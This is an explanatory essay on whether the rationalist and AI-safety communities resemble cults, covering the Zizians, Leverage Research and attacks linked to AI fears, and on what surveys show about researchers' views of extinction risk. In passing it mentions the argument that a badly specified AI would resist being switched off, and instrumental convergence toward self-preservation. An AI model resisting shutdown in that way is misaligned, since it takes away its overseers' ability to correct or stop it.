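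Police connect six deaths to the group. In November 2022, several members were about to lose their home on a property in Vallejo, California. According to SFist's *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering* (2026), they allegedly attacked the landlord, Curtis Lind, with knives and a sword. Lind lost an eye, and he shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian. That New Year's Eve, someone shot and killed Rita and Richard Zajko, the parents of another member, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, an attacker stabbed Lind to death, a day after the district attorney had identified him as the only eyewitness to the 2022 attack. Within days, Border Patrol agent David Maland and a member named Ophelia Bauckholt died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont.

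In February 2026, seven people with ties to the group known as the Zizians were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had reached trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. In June, prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, which she denies. Moise (2026) reports in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that LaSota faces no charge over any of the deaths and has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge. LaSota will represent herself in the gun case, according to Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026). Her lawyers have said she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

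None of the six people who died worked on AI, and none of the attacks targeted an AI company. The Zizians are linked to the rationalists more by how they reasoned. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people for Asterisk in 2025, blames an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. The group had argued for years that a person should always escalate when threatened. The idea resembles deterrence, since nobody gains by threatening someone who is certain to fight back whatever the consequences. But deterrence works only on people who know about the policy and believe it, and a landlord or a border agent would have had no reason to do either.

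Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, because it has no former members to interview. Maximilian Snyder, the man accused of killing Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, which does not fit the usual picture of a cult leader who controls followers through threats or sleep deprivation.

### Definitions and criteria

The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge defined a cult as a deviant religious organization with novel beliefs and practices, according to the University of Virginia's *Cult Group Controversies*. A sect is also deviant but has traditional beliefs. This definition of a cult does not depend on violence or abuse, so a harmless group with new beliefs can be a cult, and abusing its members does not make an established church one.

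Stark and Bainbridge also divided cults into three types, which the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* distinguishes by how organized they are and how much they involve people:

- **Audience cults** have almost no organization. *Cults and Sects* gives the following of a popular author or lecturer as an example.
- **Client cults** have organized providers who offer a specific benefit, such as psychotherapy or spiritual guidance. The clients have moderate ties to one another.
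- **Cult movements** try to meet all of their followers' spiritual needs, and ICSA Today adds that they demand a high level of commitment.

In ordinary speech, "cult" is an accusation. *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* says that people reserve the word for religions "of which we disapprove". The sociologist James Richardson describes how this strongly negative popular use took the term over from scholars, and he discusses proposals that researchers stop using it and that courts exclude it from legal proceedings. In the Zizian case, a Maryland state trooper wrote after LaSota's arrest that the suspects had ties to the "Zizians Cult". A juror who hears that phrase may treat a disputed description as a fact about the defendants.

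The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered criteria that fit the popular accusation better, because they concern how a group treats its members. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he drew on interviews with people who had gone through political indoctrination in Communist China, and described eight features:

1. **Milieu control.** The group controls what members hear and whom they talk to.
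2. **Mystical manipulation.** Leaders arrange experiences that seem spontaneous and appear to prove a higher purpose.
3. **Demand for purity.** Members must meet an impossible standard and feel guilty when they fail.
4. **Confession.** Members reveal their private faults to the group.
5. **Sacred science.** The doctrine is beyond question and supposedly scientific as well.
6. **Loaded language.** Jargon and slogans bring thinking to an end.
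7. **Doctrine over person.** When a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the member must be mistaken.
8. **Dispensing of existence.** The group decides who has a right to exist, sometimes only in a figurative sense.

Some of Lifton's subjects had been prisoners, so it is debatable how well his criteria apply to groups that people join freely. There was already a major dispute over whether recruits to new religions had been "brainwashed" when *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) reviewed the research. Barker had studied the Unification Church (the "Moonies") and found that most people who attended its workshops never joined.

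Lifton also did not say how many features make a group a cult. Spencer Greenberg suggests on his podcast Clearer Thinking that people associate perhaps five to ten traits with cults and start to find a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. He adds that they do not always distinguish such a group from one that has them all.

### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Leverage Research, a Bay Area organization that was most active in the 2010s, tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers drew diagrams of one another's minds and practiced "belief reporting", in which a person set a firm intention to be honest and then said what they "really" believed. People could mistake a passing mood for a real belief. Asterisk gives the example of someone who reports not loving their partner and ends the relationship, when they were only briefly irritated.

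When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers turned to massage-like "bodywork" and then to the occult. At first they used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people unnoticed. Many later came to believe the occult was a real way to influence the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries could mean working around colleagues' beliefs about demons. The organization eventually broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

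Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated one another, and relied on the organization for meals, transport and therapy. Each team kept its work secret from the others, so the healthier teams could not check the rest. Interviewees said that no single leader was to blame. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be unable to sleep because of panic attacks from a session in which she had been broken down. Zoe Curzi, a former Leverage employee, published an account in 2021 of the psychological harm she suffered there.

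Leverage was well connected within effective altruism. It organized early EA conferences, and Oliver Habryka has written that its people once held the top two jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating charity. The charity now discusses its history with Leverage on a web page about its mistakes.

Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival that borrowed its ideas from a role-playing game. It came closer to the stereotype of a cult, because its leader, Brent Dill, had great influence over members and taught them that people do everything for hidden selfish reasons. When a follower objected to Dill's behavior, Dill asked several others about it and sent those who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Members have accused him of sexual abuse, and one said that people in the camp were coerced into taking drugs. The same person thought that Dill's cynicism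 did even more harm, because it took so long afterward to trust anyone.

Accounts by former members need careful reading. Aeon's *There's no sharp distinction between cult and regular religion* explains that three sociologists coined the term "atrocity tale" in 1979 for lurid stories about the Moonies. Distressed former members often told these stories, and activists used them, true or not, to justify extreme measures against the whole movement. But dismissing all such accounts would be just as careless, since former members are often the only people free to describe abuse. The interviews in Asterisk are more credible than most because they include good experiences as well as bad ones. One Black Lotus member, for example, had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of a dozen people, and he discovered that he was good at it.

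### Brennan's explanation

Brennan compared these groups with others in the same community that had turned out well. At Benton House, the first rationalist group house, residents learned to drive, got programming jobs and played games that tested whether their confidence matched their accuracy. People in the harmful groups spent their days talking about psychology and one another. One remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of future selfishness. Even within Leverage, the team developing a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams that analyzed one another's minds. Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, and this kind of feedback keeps a group's beliefs tied to reality, whereas a theory about a friend's hidden motives can be made to fit anything the friend does.

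Many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary to threats, isolation and manipulation. Brennan's interviewees mostly disagreed and called beliefs the core of the problem. Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and people who will break ordinary rules to reach a goal. Someone who does both because of a bad theory can do far more damage than someone who merely believes it. Jessica Taylor, who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, added that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts often still hand their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities".

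Brennan thinks the fear of extinction from AI makes this worse. If humanity may soon die, a career as a nurse or a novelist can seem pointless, yet most people lack the skills to work on AI safety. Some of them attach themselves to any project that promises to help, or agree to session after session meant to cure the procrastination that keeps them from saving the world. The stakes also make small events feel enormous. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that an argument over who washed the dishes can seem about as important to someone in this state as a gunfight with the police.

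This explanation is plausible, but ten interviews cannot test it. Thousands of people have read the same essays, feared the same catastrophe and hurt nobody, so the beliefs alone cannot be enough to make a group abusive. Brennan also describes many Bay Area groups outside the rationalist community that became obsessed with their members' inner lives, which suggests that a belief in AI doom is not necessary either. A better test would follow similar groups with and without that belief and compare how many became abusive.

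Brennan mostly advises people who worry about joining such a group to keep other options open, by having friends outside the community and keeping their work, housing and therapy separate. Brennan also advises them to distrust any long chain of reasoning that concludes it is acceptable to hurt someone.

### The Bay Area rationalist community

The wider community holds something like religious services. In December 2025 nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for Secular Solstice, an annual event with a live band, a 28-person choir and readings. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, writes that the chandeliers dimmed one by one as the program moved from the distant past toward the future. At the darkest point the organizer, Raymond Arnold, sat at the edge of the stage and told the audience he didn't think they were going to make it. Arnold, who puts the chance of an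 AI catastrophe above 50 percent, started the event in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment and has called himself a kind of "village priest".

A ritual does not make a community harmful, and this one is unusually open about its purpose. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, made a more serious criticism of the rationalists to The New York Times in August 2025. He said that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to ignore their common sense about present problems and concentrate on a fantastical future. AI ethicists similarly complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. But Epstein's criticism works only if the future in question really is fantastical. If the danger is real, it can be reasonable to neglect some present problems to prepare for it.

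On LessWrong, a member of the community replied to the Times article by going through a popular list of ten warning signs of a cult. He pointed out that the movement has no central leadership, that its members constantly criticize one another, that people who leave usually keep their friends, and that EA had paid prizes to its critics. He accepted only one sign, the feeling of never being good enough. A commenter then went through the same list as a devout Mormon might, and found that Mormonism did about as well. An insider can usually find an innocent answer to each item on such a list, so the original reply is more persuasive where outsiders can check it, as with the prizes.

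Women in these overlapping communities have reported sexual misconduct. In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women connected to effective altruism, who described behavior ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The member who replied to the Times wrote that he could "confidently" say that abuse was no more common among rationalists than elsewhere, but he gave no figures, and the seven accounts don't show that it is more common. Even an ordinary rate of abuse would be a reason for concern, because when colleagues are also housemates, lovers and judges of grant applications, a woman who complains about one man risks her home, career and friendships.

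The number of harmful groups is also hard to interpret. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which hurt nobody. If there were six groups of 30 members each, and 6,000 people had been part of the community over the years, 3 percent of them would have passed through such a group. Nobody knows whether that is high for young people who move to an expensive city to join an idealistic cause. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting.

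### The wider field

Most people who work on AI safety are employees of AI companies, academics or civil servants at bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Many have never attended a Solstice. They disagree openly about the size of the danger, publish much of their work, and can go home to people who have never heard of LessWrong. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, cited in ICSA Today, described cults as innovative, fervent groups that become less fervent and better organized if the mainstream accepts them. AI safety has changed in a similar way as governments and companies have taken it up, although a few funders and friendships still influence it greatly.

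Stark and Bainbridge's types and Lifton's criteria give very different results for the four groups. The ratings in the table are judgments based on published accounts, which are especially thin for the Zizians. Stark and Bainbridge's types have to be applied loosely, because most people in all four groups would say they are not religious.

| | Zizians | Leverage Research | Bay Area rationalists | Wider AI safety field |
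|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest type of cult | Cult movement, with an audience online | Client cult that became more like a cult movement | Audience cult with a close-knit core | None |
| Milieu control | Strong | Strong in some teams | Little | Little |
| Mystical manipulation | Unknown | Some | Little | Little |
| Demand for purity | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Confession | Unknown | Strong | Some, in small circles | Little |
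| Sacred science | Strong | Some | Little | Little |
| Loaded language | Strong | Strong | Some | Some |
| Doctrine over person | Strong | Strong | Little | Little |
| Dispensing of existence | Strong, if the murder charges are true | Little | Little | Little |

Leverage is rated only "some" for sacred science because its researchers noticed that their theory was failing and looked for others, even if what they found was worse. Leverage matches several of Lifton's criteria, but nobody has linked it to a killing, so the criteria are a better guide to how a group treats its members than to whether it will turn violent. *Clubs, Neotribal Enclaves, and Cults* argues for distinguishing secretive, deceptive and isolating groups from relatively open experiments in identity. By that standard, much of Leverage counts as harmful, but the wider rationalist community mostly does not.

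"Cult", in the popular sense, is therefore a fair description of the Zizians, if the accusations are true, and of parts of Leverage, but not of the whole safety community. Critics who apply it to everyone who fears AI are judging thousands of people by the conduct of a few dozen. The community's defenders are also wrong when they treat these groups as unrelated to it, because the groups recruited from it and used its ideas, and Leverage helped run its conferences.

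### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had earlier said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. He also had a manifesto that listed AI executives to kill. This attack was plainly about AI, unlike the deaths linked to the Zizians.

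OpenAI had an earlier scare in late 2025, when it locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat of violence from a cofounder of Stop AI, a small protest group. The group announced it had expelled him. Other members had also kept him from using the group's money for weapons, according to an account on the EA Forum.

Abrams argues that apocalyptic language contributes to such violence. People who think the end is near will accept greater risks and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision in this way, and white supremacists have attacked people and infrastructure to try to bring down the existing system. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent bombs for nearly 20 years because he believed that modern technology would end in disaster. Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to avoid "doomerism".

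Belief in a coming apocalypse is far too common to predict violence on its own. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone. Frightening talk could still increase violence. If it raised the number of attackers from one in 100 million to five, nearly every listener would remain peaceful, but four more people would be killed or nearly killed. Showing such an effect would require comparing violence over time or between audiences, and Abrams offers only individual cases.

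Abrams's call for a narrative based "on facts and not fear" is also harder to follow than it sounds, because a sober estimate can be frightening. Dario Amodei, for example, puts the chance of things going very badly at 10 to 25 percent, which is worrying in any tone. Someone who believes that estimate can avoid theatrical language, but would mislead the public by withholding the number. Many of the alarming remarks that Abrams quotes came from the heads of AI companies, including Altman.

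People who give the starkest warnings generally reject violence by individuals. In TIME in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Critics treated this as a call to violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant states enforcing a treaty, and that individual attacks would be wrong and would not stop AI. The distinction is sound, since every law ultimately rests on state force. But it may not restrain a reader who accepts the danger and sees no government acting, so it helps when speakers repeat that attacks are wrong and would fail.

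The dispute gives worried people another reason to keep quiet. An AI researcher who fears extinction may now expect colleagues to blame the next attack partly on any public warning.

### What a group's character implies about its claims

Duncan argues that people must understand the community behind the AI warnings to judge how serious the warnings are. Cegłowski gave similar advice in 2016, when he told his audience to look at the robes before listening to the reasoning. Whether this is good advice depends on what the community offers as evidence.

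If the safety community offers testimony, its character matters a great deal. A likelihood ratio measures how far testimony should change a listener's mind. It is the chance that the speaker would make a claim if it were true, divided by the chance that the speaker would make it if it were false. If a group's members would say AI is dangerous 90 percent of the time whether or not it was, the ratio would be 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, and their testimony should not change a listener's mind. The table uses invented figures to show how hearing one person say AI is dangerous affects a listener who begins with a 10 percent belief that it is.

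| Speaker | Would assert the danger if it were real | Would assert it if it were not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a closed group | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| Member of a group with some pressure to agree | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Independent expert | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

To get the last column, the listener turns 10 percent into odds of 1 to 9, multiplies them by the ratio and converts the result back into a percentage. For the independent expert, the odds become 6 to 9, which is 40 percent.

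Pressure to conform greatly reduces the value of a group's testimony, even if most members are honest. Suppose that, without pressure, members would assert the danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent if it were not. Their assertions would then be three times as likely if the danger were real. If the group begins to punish doubt and two thirds of the doubters start claiming to be worried, those figures rise to about 97 and 77 percent, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. A listener who initially put the chance of danger at 10 percent would have raised it to 25 percent on hearing a member assert the danger, but would now raise it only to about 12 percent. A community that wants outsiders to believe its warnings therefore has a strong interest in making doubt safe to express.

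The number of believers can mislead in the same way. Ten independent speakers, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise a listener's estimate from 10 percent to about 87 percent. If nine of them were repeating what the tenth had told them, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. The safety community is somewhere in between, because many of its researchers learned about the danger from the same few writers but have since examined it for themselves. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are more useful witnesses than another longtime LessWrong reader, because they built their careers and reputations elsewhere before they began to warn about extinction.

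Nobody has measured these ratios for any real group, and calling a group a cult does not establish them. Members of the wider safety field disagree with one another too often for their ratio to be exactly 1. A doubter's testimony from inside a worried group can also be especially informative. If a member would deny the danger 5 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not, a single denial should cut the listener's odds that the danger is real to a quarter of what they were.

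Unlike testimony, an argument can be examined without trusting the person who makes it. If a safety researcher argues that a machine with a badly chosen objective would resist being switched off, a critic has to find a false premise or a faulty step, and pointing to the researcher's odd living arrangements does neither. Similarly, the Zizians were also radical about animal rights, but the murder charges against some of them are not evidence about whether chickens suffer on factory farms.

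A group's character can still affect which arguments reach the public. A closed community may develop every argument for its view and few against it, as Nuño Sempere suspected had happened with AI risk. An outsider who finds each argument convincing should look for missing counterarguments before changing their mind much. Some claims also rest partly on testimony that outsiders cannot check. When an AI company says it has seen alarming behavior in a model it will not release, outsiders have to ask how likely the company would be to say so if it weren't true.

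The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger. An executive whose company earns billions from AI chips might be 90 percent likely to call the risk of extinction nonsense, whether or not it was, so this denial would also have a likelihood ratio of 1. Neither Yann LeCun's income from AI nor his scientific standing settles whether his argument that intelligence brings no desire to dominate is correct.

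## What surveys of AI researchers show about their private views

Confidential surveys are the best available guide to what AI researchers privately think. In one of the largest, about half of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In another, only about 3 percent named existential risk when asked what worried them most. Both results could be true of the same people, since a researcher can see a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about something else.

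### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two rounds went to authors at two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 the team invited authors from six publication venues, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median researcher in each of the first three rounds gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction.

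The team collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered one of three slightly different versions of a question about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across the three versions, the mean answer was 18.2 percent. Fifty-one percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The median on the most general version was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023.

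A median of 10 percent is the answer of the researcher in the middle, not the share of researchers who expect disaster. If eleven researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent, the median is the sixth answer, 10, and the mean is 18. Six of the eleven give at least 10 percent, and three give at least 25. These answers are invented, but they produce figures close to the real ones and show how much disagreement the summary can hide. Two of the eleven see no danger at all, while another thinks disaster is more likely than not.

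The doubling of the median looks like a surge of fear, but it could have come from a small change. People tend to answer in round numbers. If 49 percent of respondents say 10 or more and the next largest group says 5, the median is 5. If two more people in every hundred move up to 10, the median doubles. In the 2022 round nearly half of respondents already gave at least 10 percent to an extremely bad outcome, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*

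People who quote the result often shorten it. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the figure also covers futures in which everyone survives and machines are permanently in charge. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of that probability is for literal extinction. She thinks the share may be low, partly because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of control, but a poor measure of how many researchers think AI will kill everybody.

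Respondents agreed more about research than about speed. Seventy-two percent wanted more or much more AI safety research. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. By contrast, 72 percent of AI workers in the Movchan survey of October 2026 said they would support a pause. The questions differ, and opinion may have moved in two years. But Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, taken in the same month as Movchan's report, in which only about 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced systems.

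### The University College London survey

Six months before the latest AI Impacts round, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers about their worries rather than about probabilities. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site between 2020 and early 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). These included the 3,718 answers about researchers' greatest worry that Responsible AI UK also describes.

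The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk drew 3.4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal technology", and they offer the figure as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on speculative dangers.

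The figure is weaker evidence of dismissal than it seems, because no worry was common. Existential risk came up about a third as often as the most frequent answer, and not much less often than bias (4.5 percent) or privacy (4.0), which few people would call fringe concerns. The team also counted several related fears separately: alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 percent, or less if some answers fell into more than one category, so at least 88 percent of researchers named something else. Not all of the answers in that 12 percent were about catastrophe. One person in the alignment category worried about making important decisions with systems whose goals nobody had checked.

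Researchers in companies were somewhat more skeptical than those in universities. They were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7 percent of them named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 4 percent of the others. This slightly supports Anil Dash's impression that people inside the industry are tired of exaggeration, though 7 percent is far below the majority he describes.

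Beliefs about AGI made a larger difference. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and 5 percent of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who thought it was not inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

### How the same people could give both results

The table shows 100 hypothetical researchers who answer both surveys. The second column follows the 2024 AI Impacts results. The numbers in the third are invented and add up to roughly the UCL figure.

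| Chance they give to extinction or similar disempowerment | Researchers | Of these, name existential risk as their greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 49 | 0 |
| 10% to 24% | 25 | 1 |
| 25% or more | 26 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 3 |

Nobody in this group has lied or changed their mind. A researcher in the middle row might think there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster decades away and be certain that faked videos are already misleading voters. If someone asks her for one worry, she will probably mention the videos.

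Respondents to the AI Impacts survey, which covered both everyday harms and the classic AI disaster, also put everyday harms first. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the figure was 46 percent.

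The twenty-four people in the bottom row of the table are harder to explain. They give at least a one in four chance of a permanent catastrophe for humanity, yet name something else as their greatest worry. Some may think the catastrophe is very distant, or may be picturing a kind of disempowerment that people could live with. Others may have given a percentage because a form asked for one and not thought about it since. If many respondents are this uncommitted to their numbers, the 51 percent includes many people with no settled fear to hide.

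Researchers are also more hopeful than either headline figure suggests. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate study by Luye Bao and coauthors, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their attitudes. The largest group, about 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. In the Cybernews poll, nearly half of the researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, yet almost two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

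These results undercut claims from either side to speak for a silent majority. Half of the researchers gave the danger a 10 percent chance in a confidential survey, so it can't be that nearly all of them privately think it is nonsense. Only 9 percent said that the risks outweigh the benefits, a share that would have been far higher if most researchers were privately terrified.

### Who answers the surveys

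Most of the people these teams invited never replied. AI Impacts heard from 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analyzed responses from 4.3 percent of the people they invited.

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results. A commenter called lilly replied that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk and may not have opened the survey. This would be nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't, and which a larger sample does not correct.

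Nonresponse bias would have to be large to overturn the main result. If only 35 percent of all the researchers invited in 2024 would give at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, rather than the 51 percent in the sample, researchers with that view would have to have been nearly twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If the true share were 25 percent, they would have to have been about three times as likely. For comparison, women responded to the 2023 survey at about two thirds of the overall rate, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84 percent of it. Grace's team measured those gaps by looking up details about people who had not replied, but it could not find out their opinions about extinction that way.

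Grace gives several reasons to think that people worried about AI were not heavily overrepresented in the survey. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents, which attracts people with no interest in the topic. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so very few quit when they saw the word "extinction".

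Her best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10 percent said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could have been AI safety researchers. Among people who had thought about it a little or very little, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample, so activists did not produce the result. But some of these people could not remember ever thinking about the subject, so their 5 percent is closer to a first reaction than to an expert judgment.

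Researchers who dislike the survey may also choose not to take it. In 2024 the team let people who declined say why. Only twelve out of thousands did, and two of them objected to what such research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to present harms. Twelve responses are far too few to show how common such refusals were.

The UCL survey is more exposed to the same problem. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they accept that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Grace also points out that the team left out about a fifth of the completed surveys. They explain that they kept only those whose respondents had ticked a consent box, which is a proper reason but still removed more than a thousand people.

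### The sponsors' reputation

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 survey's questions and its ties to effective altruism. O'Donovan and colleagues also note that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk. A sponsor's name could affect who replies, especially in a field where many researchers had a low opinion of MIRI, as Jeff Kaufman found in 2017.

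In 2022 Grace tested whether an invitation's logo affected response rates, using several logos, including those of MIRI and Oxford. The rates hardly varied, but she admits the experiment was not careful, since she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. She rejects the charge that the team wanted to please its funders, saying that money for such work has been easy to find and that the team paid much of what it raised to respondents to reduce bias.

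The UCL team also has a point of view, and in its paper it urges policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Each team got a result that suits its outlook, mainly because of the question it chose. Most people give a number above zero when asked for the probability of extinction, but mostly name things that are already happening when asked for their single greatest worry. The sponsors' opinions are a better reason to examine the wording of the questions than to suspect the data.

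### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts deliberately asks about the same thing in different ways, and the answers are often inconsistent. In 2023, one random group gave a median chance of 5 percent that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Another group gave a median chance of 10 percent that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

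The forecasts of when machines will surpass people vary even more. In the 2024 round, the typical respondent gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is a collection of tasks, but they are 56 years apart. That gap is a reason not to treat any single figure from these surveys as a precise forecast.

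A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, found the largest effect of wording. They gave some participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. That would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million. People who write "5%" on an ordinary form may only mean "very unlikely".

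Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5, and that many respondents gave figures much too high to stand for a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers, whereas one would expect reflection to lower careless ones. These are good reasons to trust the upper half of the range, but weaker reasons to trust answers near the bottom, since a skeptic who wrote 1 percent could be anything from mildly concerned to completely dismissive.

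O'Donovan and colleagues make a more basic complaint, that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides how uncertain they are. A survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet in November 2026 illustrates this. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at between 60 and 80 percent. Others considered the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate, so if a form required a percentage, they would have to leave the question blank or invent an answer.

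Survey results also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. This sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts results, but the paper's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a severe series of cyberattacks could cause losses that large without threatening humanity. The study also used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and normally see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. This can correct mistakes, but it also shows participants when they are in the minority, so the final answers are a less pure record of private opinion.

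### Familiarity with the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, whose views formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with such concepts.

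Field suggests that better explanations of the basic ideas would help. Roman Yampolskiy would probably see Field's results as support for his view that many skeptics have not read the literature. But skepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who find a subject unconvincing seldom study its vocabulary. The AI Impacts results suggest that familiarity matters less than Field's results indicate, because researchers in the AI Impacts survey who had hardly thought about superhuman machines gave about the same median risk estimate as the rest.

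### What the surveys leave out

The surveys provide the least evidence about the people at the center of the dispute, the employees of leading AI companies whom Jacob Coxon and the BBC's sources were describing. These employees are probably scarce in the AI Impacts sample because their companies now publish less at the venues from which it is drawn. More than three quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organizations. If 50 of the 1,580 people in the 2024 AI Impacts sample worked at the leading companies, all 50 could have gone from unconcerned to terrified and the overall result would have changed by at most about 3 percentage points.

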